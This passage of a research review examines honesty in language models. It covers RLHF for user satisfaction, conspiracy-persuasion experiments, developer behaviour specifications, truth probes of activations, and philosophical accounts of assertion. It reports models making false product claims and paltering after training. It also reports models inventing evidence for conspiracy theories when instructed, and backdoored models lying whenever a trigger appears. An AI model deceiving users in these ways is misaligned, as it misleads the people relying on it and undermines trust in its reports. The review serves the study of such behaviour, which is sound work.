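where r is the correlation between p and y. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to each of two statements and 10% to each of two others. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts one from each pair, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it denies the likely statements and asserts the unlikely ones, r is −1 and the index is 0 again. This last model is a consistent liar, and its low score fits Frankfurt's distinction. A low index is therefore no proof of honesty, and it isn't proof of truthfulness either, because p itself may be badly wrong.

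In each of the main experiment's 3,600 scenarios, an AI assistant helped a customer choose between three products. The customer wanted a particular feature, such as 5G, but could see only the prices, while the assistant had a table of features. The researchers controlled whether the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or gave no information about it. The customer would hope that the cheapest product had the feature, so the assistant had a reason to say it did.

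Liang and colleagues then compared small Llama models from Meta before and after RLHF for the user's immediate satisfaction. When the table had no information about the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before this training and 84.5% afterwards. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. After the training, customers gave more than 80% of the answers the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48%.

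The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 on its scale from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training left the model's internal representation of the products largely intact but made its claims reflect it less. Their conclusion depends on whether a probability from a multiple-choice question measures that representation, which is hard to determine, but the model made false claims either way.

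Training also increased paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, an assistant palters when it praises an investment fund's past returns but leaves out its high risk. After training, paltering harmed customers' choices more than unsupported claims did. However, human judges rarely agreed on which answers contained paltering, empty rhetoric or vague wording, so the counts of claims about product features are more reliable evidence.

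The experiment shows the risk of rewarding a model for immediate user satisfaction. The models are small and old, and they learned from ratings of how satisfied the user was before a customer would have unpacked a phone and found that it had no 5G. Commercial developers combine several sources of reward, including checks for accuracy, so readers shouldn't expect their assistants to mislead customers 68% of the time. The test also measures telling people what they hope to hear, which is slightly different from agreeing with an opinion they have stated. But in both cases the reward depends on the approval of a user who can't see the facts.

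### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

An instruction can change what a model will say without further training. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. Almost all the theories were false.

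Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for it, and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant. The standard GPT-4o produced similar changes, a rise of 11.9 and a fall of 12.9, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference.

In the third experiment, the researchers added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of arguing against the theory hardly changed, at 10.98 points, while the effect of arguing for it dropped to 4.55. Two changes seem to explain the drop. The share of false claims in the arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and in about 15% of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory at all, often because it ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. The instruction could work only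 because the model could already tell true claims from false ones to some extent, even though it had produced false ones before the instruction was added.

Some of the effect remained, because a model can also argue for a false theory by selecting true facts and leaving out context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points, so checking each sentence would not have protected those participants.

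In the fourth experiment, newer models had explicit permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they were told to argue for the theory.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Share of claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% of conversations | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

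GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and its users believed them less afterward. All four models were among the most advanced at the time, so the difference probably reflects what their developers trained them to do rather than their capabilities.

The experiments also suggest that people don't always reward a model for agreeing with them. Across all four, counting only conversations in which the model did as instructed, overall ratings were somewhat higher for models that argued against the participant's theory. In the first experiment, however, participants gave higher ratings to the arguments of a model that supported their theory, and found it less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is because it affirmed something they already found partly credible. A second conversation correcting the false claims reversed the damage, bringing belief below where it had started.

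### The rules developers write for their models

Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic uses its document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in training. Anthropic wants Claude to be "truthful", meaning that it should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, which this report calls honesty. Separately, Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, conveying no more and no less confidence than it has.

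The word "sincerely" limits the rule to genuine first-person claims that something is true. Claude may still write things it doesn't believe when a user asks for a persuasive essay, a list of counterarguments or role-play, because these are performative assertions, which both sides know aren't direct expressions of the speaker's own views. It may also explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of it.

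The standard for sincere assertions is stricter than the one most people apply to themselves. Claude should not tell even a white lie, such as saying that it loves a present it dislikes. It also should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, which rules out both paltering and Mary's answer, or be deliberately vague to placate someone. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". The standard still leaves room for tact. If a pet has died of a preventable illness and the owner asks whether they could have done something differently, Claude can point out that things look clearer in hindsight, without having to claim that nothing could have helped.

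OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. It ranks instructions by authority, from root rules that nobody can override, through system, developer and user levels, down to guidelines. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* shows that in the February 2025 version, "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" were user-level rules, which rank below a developer's instructions, and "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline. On sycophancy, The Decoder quotes OpenAI as wanting a "firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise".

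In one example from OpenAI (2025), a confidential instruction forbids the word "delve", and a user asks whether the instructions mention it. The assistant should decline to answer rather than say no. OpenAI (2025) allows the assistant to be untruthful only as a last resort, for example when even a refusal would reveal something confidential. In another of its examples, a user says that newscasters can read the user's thoughts, and the assistant should acknowledge the experience without confirming the belief. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified what the assistant should do when a question rests on a false or unsupported premise.

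These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour, but describes it as partly a target, not a claim that the models already comply perfectly. The conspiracy experiments show how large the gap between intentions and behaviour can be. The participants didn't know that the model had instructions to mislead them, so its claims weren't performative in Anthropic's sense. Anthropic also forbids companies that build on Claude from having it give users false information that could deceive them. Claude Opus 4.6 nevertheless argued for the theory in 97% of conversations, and about two in five of its claims were false. GPT-5.2 was the model that mostly refused, even though OpenAI had ranked its rule against lying below a developer's instructions.

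## Whether models keep an internal record of what is true

Anthropic's rule is that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes. This makes sense only if Claude has something like beliefs. Ren and colleagues avoided having to settle whether models have beliefs by treating a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its beliefs. Those answers are still output, but researchers with access to a model's internal computations can also look there for a record of what is true.

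The way models learn doesn't settle whether they keep an internal record of what is true. Some sceptics argue that a system trained only to predict text can't believe anything, because truth isn't part of the loss formula. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth in many areas because it helps them do that. Telling true sentences from false ones might likewise help a model predict text.

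### How a truth probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that predicts from a model's internal numbers whether a statement is true. Each layer of the model computes a list of these numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with 32 layers, each list has 4,096 numbers.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran 1,594 statements like "The city of Paris is in France" through this model, half of them true and half false. They saved the activations at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. For each layer they then fitted the formula

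probability of "true" = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average list over the training statements, and w is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 2 and −1. A statement whose activations were 1.5 and 0.5 above average would get 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, which σ turns into about 0.92. Fitting means adjusting w until true statements get high numbers and false ones low. Researchers call the fitted w a truth direction.

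Poulis and colleagues fitted each probe on 70% of the statements and tested it on the remaining 30%, then on other kinds of statements. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always ranks false statements above true ones scores 0.

Probes often do well on simple facts. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Bürger and colleagues that correctly classified 94% of unambiguous truths and lies from the activations of a single layer. But a high score shows only that something in the activations correlates with truth in the test statements.

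### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without labelling any statements as true or false. They gave the model each claim twice, once marked as true and once as false, and searched for a direction along which the two probabilities added up to about one. This works even for claims nobody can check, such as "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even."

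Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements instead, and reported high accuracy in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that these statements included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they negated a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The method of Burns and colleagues also failed on negations.

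Herrmann and Levinstein see a general problem behind these failures. Researchers can only train and test probes on settled facts, where true statements share many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners. A probe may have learned any of these properties instead of truth. Requiring consistency doesn't rule them out, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent.

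Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) included negated statements and found truth directions that often carried over between topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain the carryover. A classifier trained only on the words of statements about cities, including negated ones, got 50% right on negated statements about Spanish translations, while Marks and Tegmark's probes got 96% and 99% on two Llama models. But when Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another, it got only 7% of "smaller than" statements right on the smaller model and 55% on the larger.

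Poulis and colleagues suggest that some of these failures depend on the layer being probed. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on similar statements but scored about 0 on ones like "Paris is not in Australia". A probe that registered only whether the city and country belong together, and ignored the "not", would produce this result. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements worked on both kinds.

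### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about things the model should have learned. Results on simple facts suggest that this condition is the easiest to satisfy.

Coherence means that the state is logically consistent and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, translated them, or rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. Probes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. In all four model families, scores fell steadily as the model assigned the wording a lower probability. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered sentences,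 so the fall wasn't just a failure of old probes to carry over to new wording. Scores fell even on questions that the model answered correctly.

Uniformity requires one method of reading the state to work across subjects. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these lists scored 0.82 on them, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. The model's activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but the probe trained on shorter lists couldn't read it. These results may understate what larger models contain, because Poulis and colleagues only tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models.

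Even in a large model, a probe trained on one kind of truth can fail on another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about fiction and ethical judgements, worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed, for example, to have a PhD in mathematics. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, including sycophantic lies. A general truth direction therefore existed, but the researchers needed examples of sycophancy to find it. A lie detector could likewise miss a kind of lie that was absent from its training examples.

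The last condition, use, requires the state to affect the model's output as a belief would. Marks and Tegmark altered activations along their truth direction and changed the model's verdicts on whether statements were true. Ying and colleagues ran a similar test with a smaller Llama model on 1,024 factual questions, measuring the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Shifting activations along directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while shifting them along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The direction that detects falsehoods most widely may therefore not be one the model relies on when it answers.

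### How much looking inside adds

A probe of a model's own answers can also learn shortcuts, such as relying on length when correct answers tend to be short. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, ruled this out by adding the word "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to judge whether the added word was right. In their balanced data, the added word was right for half of the short answers and half of the long ones, so length no longer helped. Probes trained on one set of trivia questions then scored between 0.57 and 0.74 on two other sets, which is better than guessing but far too low to rely on for a single answer.

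Some apparently hidden knowledge is also visible in a model's output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from some premises. Half of them did, and the model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. Yet a probe of its activations scored 0.96.

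Villuri and colleagues then measured how far the model's score for YES exceeded its score for NO. This margin was always positive but usually larger for valid conclusions, and ranking the conclusions by it gave 0.89 without a probe. Requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as YES raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) likewise found that adding internal activations to information from the output improved error detection by 0.002 to 0.06.

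### Degrees of confidence

People hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence, and researchers often describe models the same way, for example by saying "the model is 75% confident." In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers mean this literally, not just as shorthand for a useful number extracted from the model. Researchers who want honest models worry that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers merely by imitating a well-calibrated person, and this worry makes sense only if the model's real confidence could differ from the numbers it produces.

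Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that models have such confidence. They also doubt that the usual measurements would detect it. A researcher can try to measure how confident a model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* by asking it for a percentage, by asking it 100 times who directed the film and counting how often it answers Fincher, or by checking the probability it gives to "True" when shown the claim.

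These measures can disagree. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four signals while a user replied to a model's answers. When the user only asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its accuracy hardly changed, but its stated confidence fell, the probability it assigned to the answer's wording often rose, and the probability it assigned to the answer being true barely changed. At most one of these signals could have been tracking a single underlying level of confidence.

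The fourth signal was a probe, which Tran trained on the first answers and then left unchanged. After the user asked again, its score rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model stuck to a wrong answer. It also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model switched to it. The probe therefore seemed to follow whichever answer the model ended with, whether or not it was true. This result held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B but not for four other models.

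### Recognising a name

A model might lack a general record of truth and still contain signals that indicate whether it can recall facts about a particular person or thing. In 2024 Javier Ferrando and colleagues found such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models, some active for familiar names and others for unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the familiarity signal made the model invent facts about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss, while strengthening the unfamiliarity signal made it decline questions it could answer.

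Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. By default, part of the model steers it toward saying that it can't answer, and a familiar name suppresses that part. Claude answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer for the made-up name Michael Batkin. When the researchers turned on the signal for a known answer, Claude said that Batkin plays chess.

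The signal can also misfire on its own. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a well-known paper that he didn't write. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a paper he had written. A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. This may also be why DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Kalai, whose name is on many papers but whose birthday is probably on few web pages.

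*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) probed models' internal states before they produced any tokens, to separate questions they could answer from ones they got wrong in all eight attempts. The probes scored 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B, while predictions based only on the subject's popularity scored at most 0.60. The test left out questions that the model sometimes got right, which are probably harder to classify.

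It makes sense that this signal is easier to find than a signal for truth. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the model itself determines whether it refuses or makes something up, so its activations have to encode this. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent whether its answer is correct. In that study, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over predictions based on the prompt.

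### Comparing an answer with what the model holds

MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, doesn't require interpreting activations, but it can detect a lie only when the model has a consistent view that its statement can contradict. If a model gives a different birthday every time someone asks neutrally, no date it gives under pressure counts as a lie.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) studied belief and commitment using 334 items from MASK and 400 scenarios from two other benchmarks. With each answer, the model had to rate from 0 to 1 how likely the answer was to be correct (belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (commitment). A second model read the question, the reasoning and the answer, and flagged deception.

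In one test, the researchers told Qwen3-32B to give false answers that appeared honest. Its average commitment to the deceptive answers was 0.44, and its average belief in them was 0.07. When they also told it to sound as certain as possible, commitment rose to 0.85, while belief was 0.05.

In scenarios that gave the models a reason to deceive without telling them to, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash on average reported more commitment than belief for deceptive answers and more belief than commitment for other answers, though the gap was sometimes as small as 0.03. When shown only the question and the finished answer in a new conversation, the models still reported lower belief in the deceptive answers, averaging between 0.16 and 0.56, compared with about 0.8 for the others.

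Readers normally see only how an answer is presented. Asad and colleagues showed student volunteers pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt and asked which one they would be more likely to follow. The students chose the answer with the higher reported commitment in 78% of comparisons. The paired answers also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that commitment caused the preference. But it suggests that readers can't rely on how firmly a model commits to an answer to judge whether the model rates it as true.

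Low reported belief predicted unprompted deception fairly well, with scores between 0.72 and 0.88 for these two models. However, the reports are also model output, so a model could learn to misreport its belief just as it learns to give other false answers.

### A wrong answer can look settled

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked when a model's preference for an answer becomes stable. They gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At every token before the verdict, they calculated

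δ = log-probability of "yes" − log-probability of "no"

The researchers counted the answer as settled once the model gave at least 88% of the combined probability to the eventual answer (a δ of at least 2 or at most −2) and no longer switched to the other answer. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared.

In one version, which asked whether one sum was larger than another, the model got 54 of 64 questions right. In eight of the ten it got wrong, its internal preference, δ, had settled on the wrong answer, on average about 19 tokens early. A stable preference therefore predicted the model's upcoming answer but didn't show that the answer was right.

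Training can also make a model treat a falsehood much like a truth. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. When the trigger was present, the false answers from versions of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B had average belief scores of 0.84 and 0.87. For the Qwen model, neither belief nor commitment distinguished the false answers from the correct ones. *Did you lie?* (2026) similarly warns that models trained to lie for tests of lie detectors may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

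If researchers found an internal record that met all four conditions, they could test a model's honesty directly by comparing the record with what the model asserts. Developers could also use a reliable signal for missing knowledge to make the model more truthful, by training it to abstain whenever the signal appeared. But the record would include any falsehoods the model had learned in training, such as a wrong birthday for the minor botanist, and comparing answers with the record wouldn't reveal them.

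The record would also be hardest to interpret on disputed questions. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, which can't go into a test set because there is no agreed answer. If a probe trained on settled facts classified that claim as true, researchers would still have to determine whether it had detected that the model represented the claim as true or just what most economists in the training text had written.

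## Whether a model's output is an assertion

An honesty test compares a model's internal view with what the model asserts, so it assumes that models assert things. But people can say true sentences without asserting them. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) mentions someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to practise the pronunciation or test a microphone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street", where the speaker says the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is.

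Assertion is the act of putting a sentence forward as true, which makes the speaker answerable for it. Suppose a user asks an assistant what the capital of France is, and it outputs "The capital of France is Paris". Leighton uses this sentence in *Do LLMs Speak?* to show why it is hard to decide whether a model's output is an assertion. People rely on the sentence to plan trips and answer quiz questions, and it implies that Paris is in France and that Lyon is not the capital. But in Leighton's view, the model that produced it has no beliefs or intentions, so it is unclear whether anyone has asserted that Paris is the capital.

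### What turns a sentence into an assertion

Gottlob Frege treated an assertion as the outward sign of a judgement. Someone who asserts that Paris is the capital shows that they take this to be true. Lies are assertions too, so a speaker needn't believe what they assert. But Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that the speaker must at least be capable of belief, because assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". On Williams's account, the assistant's sentence is an assertion only if the model can have beliefs, and the evidence from its internal states doesn't settle whether it can.

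Many philosophers also think that assertion requires certain intentions. In Paul Grice's 1957 account, a speaker who says that Paris is the capital of France must intend the hearer to believe it, intend the hearer to recognise this intention, and intend that recognition to be part of why the hearer believes it. An assistant may well lack these intentions, but Williams and Bayne point out that people may not form such elaborate intentions in ordinary conversation either.

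Other philosophers define assertion by the rule that governs it. They disagree about whether the rule is to assert only what you know, what you believe, what you have good grounds for, or what is true. Whichever rule is right, an utterance is an assertion only if the rule applies to the speaker. "The capital of France is Paris" meets the standard of truth, but so does a correct thermometer reading, and nobody thinks a faulty thermometer has broken a rule about speaking. These accounts therefore also need to explain what makes the rule apply to a speaker.

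Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to undertake a commitment. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares this view with C. S. Peirce's older one, which is about the speaker's liability, and finds Brandom's more defensible. In what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons, a speaker who asserts "It rains" may not also assert "It doesn't rain", as Piwek explains, and has to give reasons if challenged. In return, hearers can repeat the claim and refer any challenge back to the person they got it from. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, follows Sanford Goldberg in calling this passing the buck.

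An assistant that says "The capital of France is Paris" will give reasons for the claim if asked, and it usually won't go on to say that the capital is Lyon. It's much less clear whether the assistant has committed itself to the claim or has only produced the text that someone committed to it would produce.

### The case for saying that models assert

Williams and Bayne think we should take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions, partly because the purpose of assistants is arguably to inform. Assistants also use text in other ways, such as asking questions, issuing warnings and telling stories. Nobody complains that the events in a short story written on request never happened, so the complaint about hallucination only makes sense if some outputs present things as facts and others don't. Much like people who have asserted something, assistants also defend and explain their claims,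 mostly avoid contradicting them, and retract them when someone shows that they are wrong.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller gave a more direct argument in 2020, quoted in Almotahari's *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025). They argued that if an airport loudspeaker announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it is also an assertion when a computer makes it, because the message has the same function and passengers learn from it in the same way. One reply is that the airline makes the assertion in both cases and the loudspeaker is only its proxy. That reply works less well for a general-purpose assistant, whose developer has never seen most of the sentences it produces.

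Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suspect that the existing theories are modelled too closely on humans. In 2021, they predicted that a more abstract theory would include a notion of assertion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever haven't developed such a theory or shown that it would be better than the current ones.

It is hard to say how many philosophers think machines can make full assertions. Almotahari writes that many do and cites nine works, while Williams and Bayne write that few do. Part of the difference comes from how they count. Almotahari's list includes Philip Nickel, who thinks ultimate responsibility for artificial speech lies with people, companies or nobody. It also includes a 2024 paper by Freiman that Williams and Bayne cite among works raising objections based on norms.

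### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system can assert only if it produces outputs with a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

A system's outputs have a descriptive function if their being true or informative helps explain why the system produces them. In the same way, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. Base models don't meet this requirement, because pretraining rewards a continuation for being likely, whether or not it is true. Butlin and Viebahn allow that training a model for correctness, or for agreement with its sources, may give its outputs this function.

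By this reasoning, whether a model has a descriptive function depends heavily on what post-training rewards. The small Llama models that Liang and colleagues trained for immediate user satisfaction probably acquired the function of pleasing customers. An assistant whose developer checks its answers against known facts is more likely to have a descriptive function, at least on subjects where the developer can check.

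Williams and Bayne give three conditions for the second requirement, sanction. Other people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can meet the first condition by trusting an assistant less after it names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Post-training on human ratings may meet the second, because the ratings change what the model produces. Butlin and Viebahn think current models do not meet the third.

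Butlin and Viebahn defend the third condition with an imaginary thermometer. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its reliability and it responds, yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts that the temperature is 14 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it. The thermometer lacks interests. To have interests, they suggest, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its environment, and they see little reason to think that current models meet either requirement.

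Developers can punish a model for bad answers by retraining it, and users can punish it by leaving. Schlangen, a computational linguist, calls this "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate". Retraining changes the model's future answers, but the conversation that contained the mistake is over, and the developer can restore the old version from a backup. Sanction requires a speaker with reasons to care for itself, and Schlangen thinks only persons have such reasons. An assistant's sentence can therefore change what users believe without entitling them to rely on it, and responsibility falls on the users, often without their expecting it. Schlangen also notes that if assertion requires personhood and models do assert, then models are persons.

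The third condition has an odd consequence. If two assistants always produced the same sentences and were equally reliable, but only one cared about anything, only that one could assert that Paris is the capital of France, even though no user could tell them apart. Butlin and Viebahn can accept this because they see assertion as a social practice in which people hold one another to account, and an information service can be excellent without taking part in it.

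### Respect between speakers

Almotahari denies that models assert for a different reason. When someone tells you that the capital of France is Paris, you normally learn it because they are cooperating with you. They take your goal into account when deciding what to say, and act accordingly. Almotahari calls this disposition discursive respect, and argues that current models lack it, in these steps:

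1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of it.
3. They are therefore incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that successful assertions typically do.
5. That ability requires being able to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't assert.

The fourth and fifth steps are about ability, so they don't exclude human liars, who could cooperate but choose not to.

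Almotahari supports the second step by looking at what we would owe a model. In a joint activity, if you take my goals into account and I ignore yours, I benefit unfairly from your effort, or "mooch". So if an assistant had discursive respect for the user who asked about France, the user would owe it respect in return. But Almotahari holds that nobody owes current models this respect. A user who reads "The capital of France is Paris" and closes the window has not mooched off the model. Almotahari concludes that current models can't have discursive respect.

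This won't persuade someone who thinks we may owe models some consideration. A defender of machine assertion could also say that an assistant does what the definition describes, since its developer has trained it to work out what users want and respond to that. Almotahari answers that genuine discursive respect gives whoever has it a claim on others, so an attitude that gives no such claim is a different attitude. I find this the least secure part of the argument. It requires us to be more certain about what we owe models than about whether they can cooperate, and what we owe them seems at least as hard to settle.

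The conclusion is also narrow, because Almotahari uses "assertion" for one particular way of passing on knowledge and accepts that other people could use the word for a wider range of statements. Users can still learn the capital of France from a model, perhaps in the way they learn the time from a reliable clock.

### Following a norm and owning it

Much of the debate about meaning in language models concerns whether their words refer to things in the world. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau argues that answering this would leave the question of factuality largely unresolved, because a model's words may refer successfully while its statements are false or unstable. For example, the words in "The capital of Australia is Sydney" must refer to Australia and Sydney for the sentence to be false. Drawing on Brandom's approach, Poibeau focuses instead on assertion, commitment and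 accountability.

Leighton divides commitment into responsiveness to norms and ownership of them. A model is responsive if it adjusts its output when someone corrects it and keeps the conversation on track. It would own the norms only if it treated its claims as commitments for which others could hold it to account. Leighton thinks that current models are responsive but don't own the norms, and that responsiveness is enough for them to take part in language. But *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that they conform to statistical regularities rather than genuinely responding to norms of inference.

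Sycophancy gives some support to the harsher view. In Brandom's game, a speaker should withdraw a claim when someone gives a good reason against it. A sycophantic model may withdraw a correct answer when a user challenges it just by claiming to have a PhD, without giving a reason against it. How often this happens depends on the model and its training, so sycophancy doesn't show that models in general can't respond to reasons.

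If a model's answer creates a commitment, it is also unclear whether that commitment belongs to the model, the conversation or the company. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked repeatedly for Kalai's birthday. A person who did that would owe us an explanation. Separate conversations with a model use the same parameters, but unless the developer adds a memory, one conversation contains no record of what the model produced in another.

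Williams and Bayne take a middle position, comparing chatbots with toddlers. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what they did today seems to be making an early form of assertion, even though they may not fully grasp the word or care about their reputation. Children acquire the relevant abilities gradually, so Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, meaning it has only some features of assertion, or has them only to a limited degree. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mix of abilities.

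On this view, many objections to chatbot assertion show only that a feature is partly missing. A model without sight may still partly understand "red", as a blind person can. Models also have internal states that are somewhat like beliefs, and perhaps others that are somewhat like intentions. Williams and Bayne cite a 2023 study by Todd and colleagues that found compact internal representations of tasks such as naming a country's capital. Changing these representations could make a model start or stop performing the task. An internal state that makes the model name a capital is far from an intention to inform the user, but it guides action partly as an intention would.

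In 2022 Green and Michel doubted whether something could be a speech act only to some degree. I think degrees make sense for abilities such as understanding, but less sense for being answerable for a claim. A toddler can half understand "dinosaur", but it's harder to see what it would mean to be half bound to give reasons for "The capital of France is Paris". The nearest thing may be the partial responsibility that adults give children for what they say, partly to teach them. The self-calibrating thermometer is a further difficulty because it meets two of the three conditions for sanction. It may therefore count as a proto-asserter too, unless the other features, such as defending and explaining claims, matter enough to exclude it.

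### Whether the output is bullshit

Harry Frankfurt uses "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to truth. A typical bullshitter is someone like a student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound knowledgeable. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt on the bullshitter: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise". The student, for example, pretends to be reporting what the book says.

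In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea of bullshit to ChatGPT. As Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* recounts, they distinguished soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They argued that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to produce convincing text rather than to represent the world. More tentatively, they suggested that it may also produce hard bullshit, if its design to seem concerned with truth counts as an intention.

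The charge that a base model is indifferent to truth is correct but not very informative. The model would continue a fairy tale as readily as a news report, and it isn't pretending to inform anyone. Springer Nature Communities objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit doesn't fit a system that isn't an agent. Dice are also indifferent to truth, and calling them bullshitters would tell us nothing about them.

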